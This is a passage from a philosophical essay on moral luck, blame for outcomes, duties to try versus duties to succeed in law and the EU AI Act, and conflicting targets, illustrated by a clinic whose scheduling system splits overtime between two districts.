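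Zimmerman argued that Ada was no more blameworthy than Bruno because she had no further control over events once she had fired. Tiffany replies that this shows only that Ada and Bruno have the same R. It leaves open whether killing someone is more wrong than trying to and failing. If it is, Ada deserves more blame even though she and Bruno had the same control. Control alone also cannot explain every difference in blame. An attacker who means only to wound may have as much control as Ada, but nearly everyone would blame that attacker less.

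The obvious answer is that the attacker who means only to wound shows a better quality of will, the degree of concern or disregard for what matters morally that a person's conduct shows. On this view, Ada and Bruno do equal wrong because they show the same disregard for life. Tiffany objects with a case about two professional dancers. A gunman shoots one of them in the leg and ends her career. Someone else tries to do the same to the other, but a falling chandelier stops the bullet, and two years later she is a principal dancer. Tiffany thinks it would be appropriate for the injured dancer to resent her attacker more than the other dancer resents hers. Peter Graham disagrees about a similar case and thinks no level of resentment fits one attacker but not the other. The injured dancer certainly has more to grieve over, and it is hard to tell whether the cases feel different because she has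 a stronger complaint against her attacker or because she has lost more.

Tiffany's other argument concerns unfinished attempts. A woman joins a plot to kill someone and starts to track the victim's movements, but the police arrest her on an unrelated charge. Suppose she would have committed the murder if she had had the chance at the time. Her will seems as bad as Bruno's, so if blame depends only on quality of will, she is as blameworthy as Bruno, and as Ada. Tiffany finds that incredible and concludes that blame depends partly on how far an attempt gets. But how far this attempt got was partly a matter of luck. If luck can affect blame in that way, it seems arbitrary to deny that it can also affect blame through results.

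I think a defender of equal blame has a reasonable reply. The arrested woman could still have changed her mind before she fired a shot, while Bruno kept to his plan past his last chance to drop it. Keeping to a murderous plan that long is part of what he willed and did. So Bruno may deserve more blame than the woman without Ada deserving more than Bruno. Tiffany accepts that the paper has no argument against those who hold that people are blameworthy only for states of mind, and allows that the debate may end in conflicting intuitions.

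The four views can be compared on three cases: Ada's killing, Bruno's near miss, and the harmless attempt by the man who did not know his gun was empty.

| View | Death | Near miss | Harmless attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck changes scope only | Blame for a death | Same degree of blame, but not for a death | Same degree of blame, but not for a death |
| Luck changes neither scope nor degree | Blame for willing to kill | The same blame for the same thing | The same blame for the same thing |
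| Internal and external responsibility | Full internal responsibility, and external responsibility for the death | Same internal responsibility, and external responsibility for the danger | Same internal responsibility, and almost no external responsibility |
| Harm can make an act more wrong | Most blame | Less blame, unless the shot did other serious harm | Less blame |

Near misses often do more harm than philosophers' examples suggest. A person who hears a bullet pass overhead may be afraid to leave the house for months. On Tiffany's view, this fear could add to the blame Bruno deserves, even though it would be a matter of luck whether his victim noticed the shot.

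### Good aims that fail

Suppose two strong swimmers each try to rescue a drowning person. One succeeds. A current that nobody could see from the shore drives the other rescuer away, and the person he was trying to reach drowns. If the control principle is true, both rescuers deserve equal praise. Immanuel Kant had this kind of case in mind when he wrote that a good will that achieved nothing, despite its greatest efforts, would still shine like a jewel.

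Most of the views about Ada and Bruno extend easily to the rescuers. For Zimmerman, only the successful rescuer is praiseworthy for saving a life, but she is no more praiseworthy than the one who failed. For Khoury, both are praiseworthy for the same willing. Under the internal and external concepts, the survivor can owe special thanks to the woman who pulled him out, although the man who failed is just as admirable. Hartman accepts good moral luck as well as bad, so success might earn more praise on his view. He says that anyone who wants a chance of good moral luck should do good things with good foreseeable results. Tiffany's formula is about wrongdoing, but a matching formula for praise could multiply how good an act was by how responsible the person was for it. Applying it would require deciding whether a successful rescue is a better act than a failed one.

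So luck in results seems to raise the same problem for credit as for blame, though the two may differ in other ways. Hartman mentions that Wolf and Dana Nelkin do not think the conditions for praise and blame are the same. They might require that a person had a fair opportunity to avoid an act to be blameworthy for it, but not to be praiseworthy for it. A woman who could not have brought herself to leave a child in the water might then deserve full praise for saving the child.

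Philip Swenson has tried to put numbers on credit for a rescue. Alice walks by a river, sees a drowning child and saves him. Claire takes a similar walk and sees no one, though she would probably have saved a child too. It seems unfair that only Alice had the chance to earn praise. Swenson supposes that Alice had a 90% chance of completing the rescue, for which she earns 10 units of praise, and that she would otherwise have earned 90 units of blame. Her expected score was therefore

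0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−90) = 0

which is the same as Claire's. Hartman doubts that praise and blame are precise enough for such sums to come out equal for everyone. The example also works only if the other 10% is the chance that Alice chooses to walk on. If it includes the chance that a current defeats her, the sum would give her 90 units of blame for failing at something she did her best to do.

None of these views blames the rescuer who failed for the drowning, because he neither caused nor willed it. He may still feel something like agent-regret and wonder whether he should have entered the water further upstream. If he ignored a rope lying beside him, he can be criticized for how well he tried.

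Most missed goals are more like a lost game than a drowning. David Enoch describes a basketball coach choosing a player for the last shot of a tied game. We can judge her choice by what she knew about the players' chances, whether or not the ball goes in. Enoch thinks moral judgement can work the same way, and that we have reason to want it to, because how well someone acts in the circumstances they face predicts their future conduct better than one result does. The clinic's directors could judge the scheduling manager this way, by asking what the manager knew about demand, staff and overtime when making the decisions, and treating the 23.5 days as evidence about those decisions. One result is weak evidence if demand varies a lot, and stronger evidence if similar clinics with similar patients regularly do better.

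### Experiments on outcome bias

People find it hard to judge a decision without being influenced by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five studies in which undergraduates read about medical decisions and gambles, then rated the thinking behind each decision, the decision-maker's competence, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. In one case, a doctor decides to operate on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of patients. In some versions the operation succeeded, and in others the man died. The students gave better ratings when things had gone well, although they knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known. When asked, students said that outcomes should not count in such ratings.

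These students mostly rated decisions rather than assigning moral blame. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and Punishment*, studied moral judgements directly. He varied what a person in a story believed and wanted, and whether anyone came to harm, then asked participants how wrong the act was or how much blame or punishment it deserved. Judgements of wrongness depended mainly on the person's beliefs and desires, while judgements of blame and punishment also depended on whether the person had caused harm.

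At first sight, this supports the ordinary feeling that Ada deserves more blame than Bruno. It fits less well with Tiffany's explanation that harm adds to blame by making an act more wrong. If that were so, we might expect people to rate harmful acts as more wrong, but harm had only a small effect on those ratings. Cushman also found that people blamed a failed attempt less when the victim suffered the intended harm from an unrelated cause than when the victim suffered no harm. It is hard to see how such judgments could reliably show what anyone deserves, since the attempt was the same and the result was worse.

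Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery tested whether outcomes still affect blame when people compare two cases directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that participants who read two stories differing only in their outcome tended to judge the two people equally blameworthy. When each participant read just one of the stories, those who read the more harmful version assigned more blame. Nearly all of this difference arose because they also judged the person in that story to have been more negligent. They seem to have inferred the negligence from the harm.

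This makes the intuition that Ada is more to blame than Bruno weaker evidence for resultant moral luck. If people blame her more because they suspect she was more careless or more determined, their reaction rests on a mistake about the case, and defenders of equal blame already accept that carelessness and determination matter. The experiments alone cannot show that outcomes are irrelevant to desert, and people who see both stories together might also be trying to look consistent. But a reaction that disappears once people see the relevant comparison is weak support for a moral principle.

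The same comparison could help the clinic's directors judge the manager. They could imagine a report that describes the same decisions but ends with a mean wait of 20 days. If they would have praised the planning in that report, they need a better reason than the 3.5-day shortfall to call it careless in this one.

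## Duties to try and duties to succeed

If you promise to drive a friend to the airport and your car won't start, you have broken the promise, though your friend may forgive you. You would have kept a promise to try, as long as you really tried. A shortfall breaches a duty only if the duty was to succeed. So before the clinic's directors ask how much blame the manager deserves for the missing 3.5 days, they need to know whether the manager owed them a mean wait of 20 days or a proper effort to reach one.

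### The duty to try to do well

Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and a choice of three drugs. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill has no way to tell which is which. Mason (2017), in *Do the Right Thing*, uses this case, which comes from Donald Regan and Frank Jackson, to separate three senses in which an act can be right:

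- **Objectively right:** the act that would in fact be best. For Jill, this is giving whichever of B and C is the cure.
- **Prospectively right:** what a reasonable person would do given the uncertainty, which is to give drug A.
- **Subjectively right:** what the agent ought to do from her own point of view.

Jill should surely give drug A, although she knows that it is not objectively right. If she aimed at the objectively right act, she would have to risk her patient's life to treat a rash. Holly Smith devised a similar case against aiming at the prospectively right act. In it, someone knows that one of two options is what a reasonable person would choose and that the other is terrible, but she can't tell which is which. A third option is merely acceptable, and it seems that she should take it. Mason concludes that the objective and prospective senses of "right" describe an ideal, and that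 only the subjective sense gives the agent an instruction.

H. A. Prichard and W. D. Ross thought that people should do what they believe is right in the circumstances as they see them. This has the odd result that a person with horrendous moral beliefs acts rightly by following them. It also excuses careless beliefs too easily, because someone who has never checked a belief can still act rightly by following it.

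Mason argues that our subjective obligation is to try to do well by morality. She compares this to trying to be a good parent. Most parents don't know in advance which actions good parenting involves, so they have to work it out as they go, ask for advice and change course after mistakes. Trying in this sense is a long project. It requires people to know they have the goal and be ready to look for more information when the stakes justify it, but not to think about it constantly or make the maximum effort.

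In *Ways to be Blameworthy*, Mason (2019) argues that people are blameworthy in the ordinary way if they do not try, or do not try hard enough, to do well by morality. Carlsson (2021), in *A Review of Elinor Mason's Ways to be Blameworthy*, explains that this leaves no room for the usual excuses, because the duty is to try with the knowledge and control one has, and a person who did that and failed has nothing to excuse. There can still be mitigating circumstances. For someone with severe depression, trying might consist only of thinking that they ought to act.

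Mason also holds that only people with an adequate grasp of morality can try, or fail to try, to do well by it. One of her examples is Bill, who grew up in an entirely sexist environment and sincerely believes that women are too silly to have any power. On her view, people who blame a wrongdoer in the ordinary way demand that he recognise the wrong and feel remorse, and it makes little sense to demand this of Bill. People can still blame him in what she calls a detached way, feeling anger or disdain without expecting him to respond.

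### Does blame depend on trying?

In *Ways to be Blameworthy*, Mason writes that someone is trying to achieve a goal if they do what they think is most likely to achieve it well enough. Björnsson and Bykvist (2020) object in a review of the book that a half-hearted person can deceive themselves about what is most likely to work. A manager who doesn't want to telephone other clinics might sincerely believe that it would be a waste of time. By Mason's definition, this manager is trying, although Mason meant her account to rule out lazy beliefs. Björnsson and Bykvist suggest that trying should instead mean being governed by a concern for the goal that outweighs one's other goals.

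They also doubt that ordinary blame is usually about trying. People often blame someone for giving too little weight to a particular harm or risk, and only sometimes for general moral laziness. The person may realise they gave it too little weight only because somebody blames them. If blame can teach people that they did wrong, it seems too strict to blame only those who already knew, at some level, that they weren't trying.

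Markovits (2024), in *On who may be blameworthy, and how*, also argues that requiring people to know whether they are trying excludes too many people who seem to be suitable targets of praise and blame, and that detached blame is a poor substitute. Mason suggests that some politicians who act wrongly, such as Tony Blair, may be deceiving themselves about whether they are trying to do good. Markovits thinks it a stretch to say this of every politician whose actions we disapprove of, since many presumably do think they are trying to do good. Markovits prefers a moral concern view, on which blame depends on whether people cared enough about what matters, whether or not they knew they were falling short.

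In *Replies to Driver, Johnson King and Markovits*, Mason (2024) answers Zoë Johnson King by saying that most people who act wrongly out of moral ignorance should have known better, because they could have reached a better view from their own starting points if they had tried harder. Her example is an otherwise wonderful aunt who is a bit homophobic. The aunt already accepts the principles that count against her prejudice but has failed to apply them because of laziness or a blind spot. Mason adds that grasping morality means passing a threshold, and that some cases will be borderline.

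This reply implies that many ordinary wrongdoers can be blamed after all. How far it answers Markovits depends on what the aunt has to know to be blameworthy. If she only needs to know that she should treat people decently, she is blameworthy. If she has to know that she isn't trying hard enough to do so, she probably isn't blameworthy, because people with blind spots tend to think they are doing fine. The reply also makes Mason's view more like the moral concern view, since it is hard to see why the aunt should have tried harder except that she should have cared more.

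Other philosophers think Mason's conditions for blame are too weak. On what Carlsson calls the searchlight view, people are blameworthy only if they were fully aware of doing wrong, or if their act traces back to an occasion when they were. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday might have remembered it with a little more thought, but had no control over whether it came to mind. Carlsson doubts that Mason has shown why this person should have to suffer remorse.

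### Taking responsibility for an accident

A friend lends Perdita a necklace of sentimental value. Perdita takes her duty to look after it seriously and is not careless, but she loses it because she forgets where she put it. On Mason's account, Perdita did nothing subjectively wrong and is not blameworthy in the ordinary way. Mason still thinks Perdita should accept her friend's blame and let herself feel remorse. This is extended blameworthiness, in which someone without ill will takes responsibility for an inadvertent wrong.

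The "should" here comes from friendship and is not a moral demand. Mason claims that friends must be invested in how they affect each other, so if Perdita argued about the exact cause of the loss, she would show more concern for herself than for her friend. Remorse goes further than the agent-regret of Williams's lorry driver because it involves accepting blame.

Driver (2023), in *Understanding blame*, agrees that Perdita should apologise and offer to make it up to her friend. But Driver thinks a good friend would tell her there is no need to apologise, and perhaps let her buy a pizza. If that is the right response, it is hard to see how Perdita became blameworthy by apologising. Carlsson presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If remorse is fitting, Perdita seems blameworthy in the ordinary way after all. If it isn't, the needs of the friendship may give her a reason to feel it, but that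 is the wrong kind of reason, much as a bribe is the wrong kind of reason to believe something.

Mason answers that Perdita's agency is ambiguous. She did not choose to lose the necklace, but the forgetting came from her own mind and nothing obviously blocked her agency. A later paper, *Pitfalls of Being in the World* (Mason 2023), develops Joseph Raz's related idea that people see themselves as having a domain of secure competence, the things they can normally do reliably, and hold themselves responsible for lapses within it. Mason distinguishes this from merely accepting liability, which means taking on duties of repair without regarding the act as one's own. Critics could reply that Perdita needs to accept only liability, since she can replace the necklace, or do whatever comes closest, without believing that she deserves blame.

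### The view that results decide what is wrong

Someone who thinks wrongness depends on what actually happens would describe all these cases differently. On this view, Perdita wronged her friend by losing the necklace, but she is excused because she wasn't careless. The view also implies that Jill ought to give the drug that would actually be best, even though she can't tell which one it is, and the philosopher Fred Feldman accepts this.

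Advice gives this view some support. If a pharmacist who knows that drug B is the cure tells Jill that she ought to prescribe it, the pharmacist seems to be telling her something that was already true. On Mason's account, strictly speaking, Jill had no subjective obligation to prescribe drug B until she had evidence that it was best. Mason accepts this and regards it as an awkwardness of grammar, since we use "ought" for several different ideas.

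The objective view is awkward too, because it implies that a reckless doctor who happens to guess the cure acts rightly, while Jill acts wrongly by giving drug A. Its defenders can add that the reckless doctor is blameworthy and Jill is not, which seems true. But they then need a separate standard for blame, which will look much like Mason's or the moral concern view. The objective sense is still useful for finding out what went wrong and what needs repair, and Mason thinks each of the three senses has its uses.

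### Conduct and result in law

French lawyers distinguish a duty of conduct (*obligation de moyens*), which requires proper effort, from a duty of result (*obligation de résultat*), which requires the outcome itself. The jurist René Demogue made the distinction prominent in the 1920s. In 1936, France's highest civil court applied similar reasoning in the case of a woman injured after X-ray treatment. It held that a doctor promises careful treatment in line with established medical knowledge, not a cure. Legislation has since replaced contract as the basis of most medical claims, but patients still generally have to prove fault, with exceptions such as some hospital infections.

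A carrier has a duty of result. If a parcel arrives broken, the sender doesn't have to prove carelessness, and the carrier is liable even if it proves that it took care. To avoid liability, it has to prove that the damage came from a defect in the goods or from *force majeure*, an event beyond its control that it could not reasonably have foreseen or avoided. French courts also recognise intermediate duties. Someone who stores goods for another person owes only care, but has to prove that they took it if the goods are damaged.

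| Duty | Example | What the claimant must prove | How the other side can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Doctor | Treatment below the proper standard, which caused harm | The treatment met the standard |
| Conduct, with fault presumed | Person storing goods | The goods were lost or damaged | Proper care |
| Result | Carrier | The goods were lost or damaged | *Force majeure* or a defect in the goods |

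The legal duty of conduct is stricter than Mason's duty to try. A doctor who sincerely does her best but doesn't know what a competent doctor would know may have met her subjective obligation but has still breached her legal one.

Contracts often fail to specify which kind of duty they create. The UNIDROIT Principles, model rules for international commercial contracts, tell judges to consider the wording, the price and other terms, how much risk achieving the result normally involves, and how much the other party can influence performance. A high price for an easy task suggests a duty of result. A duty of conduct is more likely if success depends heavily on the customer's cooperation.

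International law imposes both duties to try and duties to succeed. In 2004 the International Court of Justice told the United States to review the cases of Mexican nationals whom the authorities had not informed of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but the US Supreme Court held that they were not bound to, and Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, in 2008. In 2009 the International Court held that the duty was one of result and that the United States had to perform it unconditionally, so the president's efforts were no defence.

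By contrast, the same court held in 2007 that the duty to prevent genocide is a duty of conduct, which means that states must use all the means reasonably available to them but need not succeed. Serbia breached this duty over the massacre at Srebrenica because it had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and did not use it. A state can't defend itself by proving that its best efforts would have failed anyway. But the court also held that a state breaches the duty only if genocide actually takes place. Breach can therefore depend partly on luck, because if two governments do equally little and genocide follows in only one case, only that government is in breach.

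### Progressive realisation

The 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers rights, such as health and education, that poor countries cannot fulfil at once. Article 2 requires each state to take steps, to the maximum of its available resources, towards achieving these rights progressively. Suppose a government aims to reduce the share of children without basic health care from 30% to 10%, and gets it down to 18%. It missed its target, but whether it breached the treaty depends on what it could have done with the money and staff it had.

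States report to a committee of experts, and Article 17 allows them to describe the difficulties that kept them from doing more. In 1990 the committee explained the limits of this flexibility. Steps must be deliberate, concrete and aimed at the goal, and a state that deliberately reverses progress must justify doing so. The ban on discrimination applies immediately. Each state must also ensure at least a minimum level of each right, and a state that blames a lack of resources for missing the minimum bears the burden of proving that it made every effort to use what it had.

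One weakness of the standard is that governments partly decide what resources are available. A state that collects little tax or spends heavily on its army can truthfully report that its health ministry has spent everything it was given. So the committee has to look at the whole budget as well as the ministry's use of its share.

### Duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, mixes the two kinds of duty in its rules for high-risk systems. (A system that only schedules routine appointments may well fall outside this category.) Judging by the wording alone, a few of them could be sorted as follows:

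- **Result:** under Article 12, a system must technically allow for the automatic recording of events. A system either can record them or can't. Most documentation duties in the Act are similar.
- **Conduct:** under Article 26, deployers must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that they use a system according to its instructions.
- **Mixed:** under Article 10, training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, which is a result, but need be free of errors only "to the best extent possible".

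Article 15 is harder to classify. It requires systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, which sounds like a duty of result, but the appropriate level may depend on what a competent developer could have achieved. The same article requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, which is closer to a duty of conduct. Courts may not follow the wording exactly, and a duty to "ensure" something could be either kind.

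### The clinic's three targets

The overtime target suits a duty of result. The system offers the overtime shifts, so it can stop offering them at 100 hours even if demand rises. If it had used 104 hours, the directors would not need to prove that anyone had been careless.

The target for the difference in waiting times between districts is less clear. The system can move appointments from one district to the other, which favours a duty of result, but a flu outbreak in one district could widen the difference for a few weeks. A sensible rule might limit the average difference over several months to 2 days, with an exception for events that nobody could have planned for. A manager could still meet the target by making the better-served district wait longer, so this duty should not be the only one.

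The target of a 20-day mean wait fits a duty of conduct best, because the wait depends on how many people fall ill and how many clinicians the directors employ, and the manager controls neither. If the manager owed only a duty of conduct, the 3.5-day shortfall is not itself a breach. The directors would have to ask whether a competent manager with the same staff and the same 100 hours would have done better. If the manager had guaranteed patients an average of 20 days, missing it would be a breach, because people can take on a duty of result by promising one.

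Patients can see how long they waited, but not the timetables the system rejected or the demand figures it used, so the rule for stored goods seems fairer to them than the rule for doctors. Once the clinic misses the target, it should have to show that it made a proper effort. It could point out that it cut the wait by 6.5 days and used all the overtime it had. The directors could not rely on the overtime so easily, since they may have been able to pay for more.

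## Goals that cannot all be met

### Shooting at two targets

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, steering a missile towards a target in each. She is skilled, but the games are difficult and she doubts that she will hit either target. Hitting either one wins a reward. She knows she can't hit both, because the machines shut down if she is about to. She shoots at both anyway, because the better chance of hitting one target outweighs the risk of a shutdown, and she hits target 1.

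Bratman denies that she intended to hit target 1, though it seems natural to say she did. She aimed just as hard at target 2, so if she intended to hit one, she intended to hit both. But it is irrational to intend two things that you know can't both happen, and her strategy was not irrational. Bratman concludes that she intended to hit neither.

Desires can conflict without irrationality. You can want to play basketball today and want to finish an essay today while knowing you only have time for one. Bratman thinks intentions are different because people build plans out of them. If you intended to do both, your plan could not work, and you might let down friends who were counting on you for the game. So Bratman thinks the player intended something more modest, such as to try to hit each target, or to hit each one if she could. He still accepts that she hit target 1 intentionally, because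 she wanted to hit it, steered by watching it and succeeded through her own skill.

Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, sets out three arguments that the player can rationally intend to hit each target. Critics say that trying to do something implies intending to do it, that intending something is just having it as a settled goal, and that people intend whatever they do intentionally. The first claim is doubtful if Holguín and Lederman are right that someone can push a wall as hard as possible while hoping it stays up. The second is harder to answer, because the player seems to have two goals. Bratman (2016) grants that it sometimes seems better to pursue one's ends through inconsistent intentions.

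Bratman's answer also becomes less plausible as the number of goals grows. *A Preface Paradox for Intention* (Goldstein 2016) describes Susan, who intends to do 20 things and learns that she cannot do them all. If we treat her like the player, she no longer intends to do any of them and only intends to try. That seems wrong, since most of the 20 may be as easy and as firmly planned as before. Richard Holton suggests a middle position, in which a person can partially intend each of two or more alternative ways to reach the same end. According to a review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, these partial intentions face weaker demands for consistency than full ones. *Do We Need Partial Intentions?* (Archer) argues in reply that ordinary intentions can account for people who follow two competing plans.

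Whoever is right, the player tried to hit target 2 and missed. In one sense she failed, but it would be silly to criticise her for that, because she wanted the reward and target 2 was only a second chance of getting it. If she had missed both targets, she would have failed to get what she wanted, though she might have played as well as anyone could.

By contrast, meeting one of the clinic's three targets doesn't make the others unnecessary. Patients still need a short wait even if the difference between the districts is small, so they lose something when the clinic meets one target and misses another.

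The player can also leave it to chance which target she hits. Núñez thinks this is why the player's strategy seems reasonable, and offers the critics a weaker rule they could accept. On this rule, it is irrational to intend two things if you believe that intending one would itself prevent the other. Suppose target 1 were so easy that the player was sure to hit it if she intended to. She would then sabotage herself by also intending to hit target 2. The clinic is closer to this version of the game, because an hour of overtime spent on one district can't be spent on the other.

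### What the clinic could have achieved

Suppose that patients in districts A and B both waited 30 days to begin with. Each hour of weekly overtime cuts the wait by 0.2 days in A and 0.1 days in B. If the clinic gives *a* hours to A and *b* hours to B, then:

wait in A = 30 − 0.2*a*

wait in B = 30 − 0.1*b*

mean wait = 30 − 0.1*a* − 0.05*b*

An hour in A does twice as much for the mean as an hour in B, but it also makes A's patients better off than B's. Some ways to divide 100 hours are:

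| Hours to A / B | Wait in A | Wait in B | Mean wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 100 | 30 | 20 | 25 | 10 |
| 30 / 70 | 24 | 23 | 23.5 | 1 |
| 35 / 65 | 23 | 23.5 | 23.25 | 0.5 |
| 40 / 60 | 22 | 24 | 23 | 2 |
| 60 / 40 | 18 | 26 | 22 | 8 |
| 100 / 0 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

The clinic can meet any two of its targets but not all three. It can reach a mean of 20 days within 100 hours by giving every hour to A, but then B's patients still wait 30 days. It can reach 20 days and keep the districts within 2 days of each other, but that takes 145 hours, 55 on A and 90 on B. Goals like these are jointly infeasible, which means the clinic could meet each one alone but cannot meet them all with the resources it has. A manager who knew these figures could not sensibly intend to meet all three, even under Núñez's weaker rule.

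With 100 hours and a difference of at most 2 days, the best split is 40/60, which gives a mean of 23 days. Giving A more hours would push the difference above the limit. So 3 days of the 3.5-day shortfall were unavoidable as long as the clinic kept to the other two targets. The system added the other half day by choosing the 30/70 split.

Only part of that half day was needed to make the districts more equal than the manager required. The clinic could have had the same difference of 1 day between the districts with a mean wait of about 23.17 days, so about a third of a day was wasted. The 35/65 split would have given patients both a shorter mean wait and a smaller difference.

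What economists call the Pareto frontier is the set of results in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. With 100 hours to divide, the frontier runs from the split that gives both districts equal waits of about 23.3 days to the 100/0 split. It includes the 40/60 split but not the 30/70 split, where A's patients wait longer than B's, so moving hours from B to A would both shorten the mean wait and narrow the gap.

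The system therefore would not have chosen 30/70 only because its training favoured equality over short waits, however strong that preference was. It may have misjudged what an hour of overtime achieves in each district, or given B's patients extra weight for a reason the manager never mentioned.

It also affects how someone could defend the result. If the clinic had ended up with the 40/60 split, they could explain why equality was worth a longer wait. Nobody can defend 30/70 that way, though there may be a good excuse for it, since a clinic has to estimate the effect of an hour of overtime and the estimate could be poor for the first few months.

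### Choosing a point on the frontier

Engineers have several ways to turn conflicting goals into a single choice. One is to add the goals together with weights. The system could look for the lowest value of

mean wait + *w* × difference

where *w* is how bad a day of difference is compared with a day of waiting. Along the clinic's frontier, each day off the mean adds six days to the difference. So if *w* is less than 1/6, the system gives every hour to A, and if *w* is more than 1/6, it makes the waits equal. The 40/60 split is never the only winner. If someone changed *w* from 0.16 to 0.17, the wait in B would drop from 30 days to about 23.

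This happens because the frontier is a straight line, and optimising a weighted sum tends to give a result at one of its ends. A designer could get results in between by penalising the square of the difference instead. A weight of 1/24 would then produce a difference of exactly 2 days, but the designer would have to know which result they wanted before they could find that weight.

Another method is to turn some goals into hard limits. If the system minimises the mean wait while keeping the difference within 2 days and overtime within 100 hours, it chooses the 40/60 split. This method also shows how much relaxing each limit would shorten the mean wait. If the manager allowed one more day of difference, the mean would fall by four hours. Fifteen more hours of overtime a week would cut it by a day. The drawback is that a difference of 1.9 days counts as harmless and a difference of 2.1 days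 as unacceptable.

The system could also put the targets in strict order and meet as many as it can, starting from the top. Whichever target comes last is the one it misses:

- If the mean wait comes last, the result is the 40/60 split and a mean of 23 days.
- If the difference comes last, A gets all the overtime and B's patients gain nothing.
- If overtime comes last, staff work 145 hours.

Ranking goals in a strict order makes it easy to see who will lose out. But it can have absurd results if the system must maximise the top goal instead of stopping at a target. A system that put equality first in this way would prefer a 30-day wait in both districts to waits of 22 days in one and 24 in the other.

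The manager's wording suggests which method the clinic should use. "At most 2 days" and "no more than 100 hours" sound like limits, while "cut the mean wait to 20 days" sounds more like an aim. A careful clerk would probably have read the instructions that way and checked with the manager before giving up on 20 days. If nobody at the clinic chooses the method and the weights or limits, the AI system will use its default settings, which might be weights that its developer chose years earlier with other clinics in mind.

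Patients in A would do best under the 100/0 split, patients in B would do best under the 0/100 split, and staff might prefer no overtime at all, so the choice isn't technical. The directors seem to have the best claim to decide, since they are responsible for both districts and control the budget. They would probably decide better from a table of waiting times than from a list of weights, because few people could guess that weights of 0.16 and 0.17 lead to such different clinics.

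### Is anyone to blame for the impossible?

The manager might defend the missed target like this:

1. Nobody is to blame for failing to do what they could not do.
2. Nobody could have met all three targets.
3. So nobody is to blame for missing the target of 20 days.

The opening premise is closely related to the principle that "ought" implies "can", which philosophers usually trace to Kant. If you can't do something, it is not true that you ought to do it, so you do nothing wrong by failing.

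The principle that people ought to do only what they can has apparent exceptions. Someone might borrow money, gamble it away and then be unable to repay it when it is due. Some philosophers, including Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, have used cases of self-inflicted inability to argue that people sometimes ought to do what they can't. Others would say that the borrower did wrong by gambling, and that the principle still holds. On either view, being unable to pay doesn't clear the borrower of blame, so anyone who relies on the principle has to ask how the task became impossible.

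Even if the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a man promises two friends in different cities that he will have dinner with each of them on Friday. He can keep either promise but not both, so the friend who eats alone can reasonably ask why he chose the other. Likewise, the conflict between the clinic's targets explains why it had to miss one of them, but not why it missed this one or why it missed by 3.5 days.

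*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives an example that helps show how much of a shortfall an agent is to blame for. If the agent does nothing, six people will die. If the agent pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. An agent who does nothing is not blameworthy for the five deaths but is blameworthy to some degree for the sixth. The clinic's 3 unavoidable days are like the five deaths, and the extra half day is like the sixth.

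But the 3 days were unavoidable only for someone who had to keep to the other two targets. The manager may have had to keep to them. The directors did not if they could have paid for 145 hours, and in that case they need a different defence, such as a better use for the money.

Someone also chose which goal to compromise, or let the system choose. Bratman describes a marathon runner who knows the race will wear down his shoes, a family heirloom. He doesn't intend to wear them down, but if he notices it happening and carries on, we would say he did it intentionally. Bratman thinks we classify actions this way partly because we want to hold people responsible for them. He quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that we can't escape responsibility for bad results we foresaw by saying we didn't want them. So a manager who protects equality knowing that it will lengthen the mean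 wait is responsible for the longer wait, but can justify it if equality was worth the delay.

The manager may also be to blame for accepting the targets, depending on how easily the manager could have discovered the conflict. Once someone knows what an hour of overtime achieves, the arithmetic takes a few minutes, but the clinic may have needed months of records to find that out. Until then, it was reasonable to accept the targets as provisional. Promising patients 20 days without checking would have been worse. Directors sometimes set targets that they don't expect anyone to reach, which can encourage people as long as everyone understands what the targets are for. If directors set an impossible target and then punish the manager for missing it, they deserve more blame than the manager does.

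Finally, suppose that after two months the records showed that 20 days would take 145 hours, and the manager said nothing. The directors could have paid for the extra 45 hours, allowed a larger difference or told patients to expect 23 days. By keeping quiet, the manager took that decision away from them. The manager cannot defend this silence by saying that the target was impossible, because the directors needed to know that. Even if the directors would have changed nothing, patients who knew about the wait might have looked for an appointment elsewhere. This criticism applies only if the manager knew about the conflict or should have known.

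Failing to warn may be the most serious of these faults, because it can make a solvable problem impossible to solve. But a warning doesn't excuse everything that happens later. A manager who told the directors to expect 23 days would still have to explain a result of 23.5 days.

### What is left over after a justified choice

Suppose the manager accepted the targets in good faith, warned the directors as soon as the conflict became clear, and then used the 40/60 split. The mean wait is 23 days, and nobody is to blame. The clinic had promised a patient in district B an appointment within 20 days, but the patient waited 24. Does the clinic still owe that patient anything?

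Philosophers use the term "moral remainder" for what an agent still owes, or may fittingly regret, after justifiably leaving an obligation unmet. Bernard Williams introduced the idea in his 1965 essay *Ethical Consistency*. He thought that conflicting obligations were more like conflicting desires than conflicting beliefs. When two beliefs conflict, you drop the one you decide is false, but when two desires conflict, the one you don't satisfy may survive as regret for what you missed. One of his examples was Agamemnon, who in Greek legend sacrificed his daughter so that his fleet could sail to Troy. Even if Agamemnon acted for the best, it would be strange if he felt that his daughter's claim on him had gone away.

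This seems to lead to a contradiction. If you ought to do one thing and you ought to do another, it is natural to infer that you ought to do both. But if you can't do both, and "ought" implies "can", then it's false that you ought to do both. Williams kept "ought implies can" and gave up the inference from two separate obligations to a joint one. On his view, the clinic could owe something to the patients in each district without having a joint obligation that it couldn't meet.

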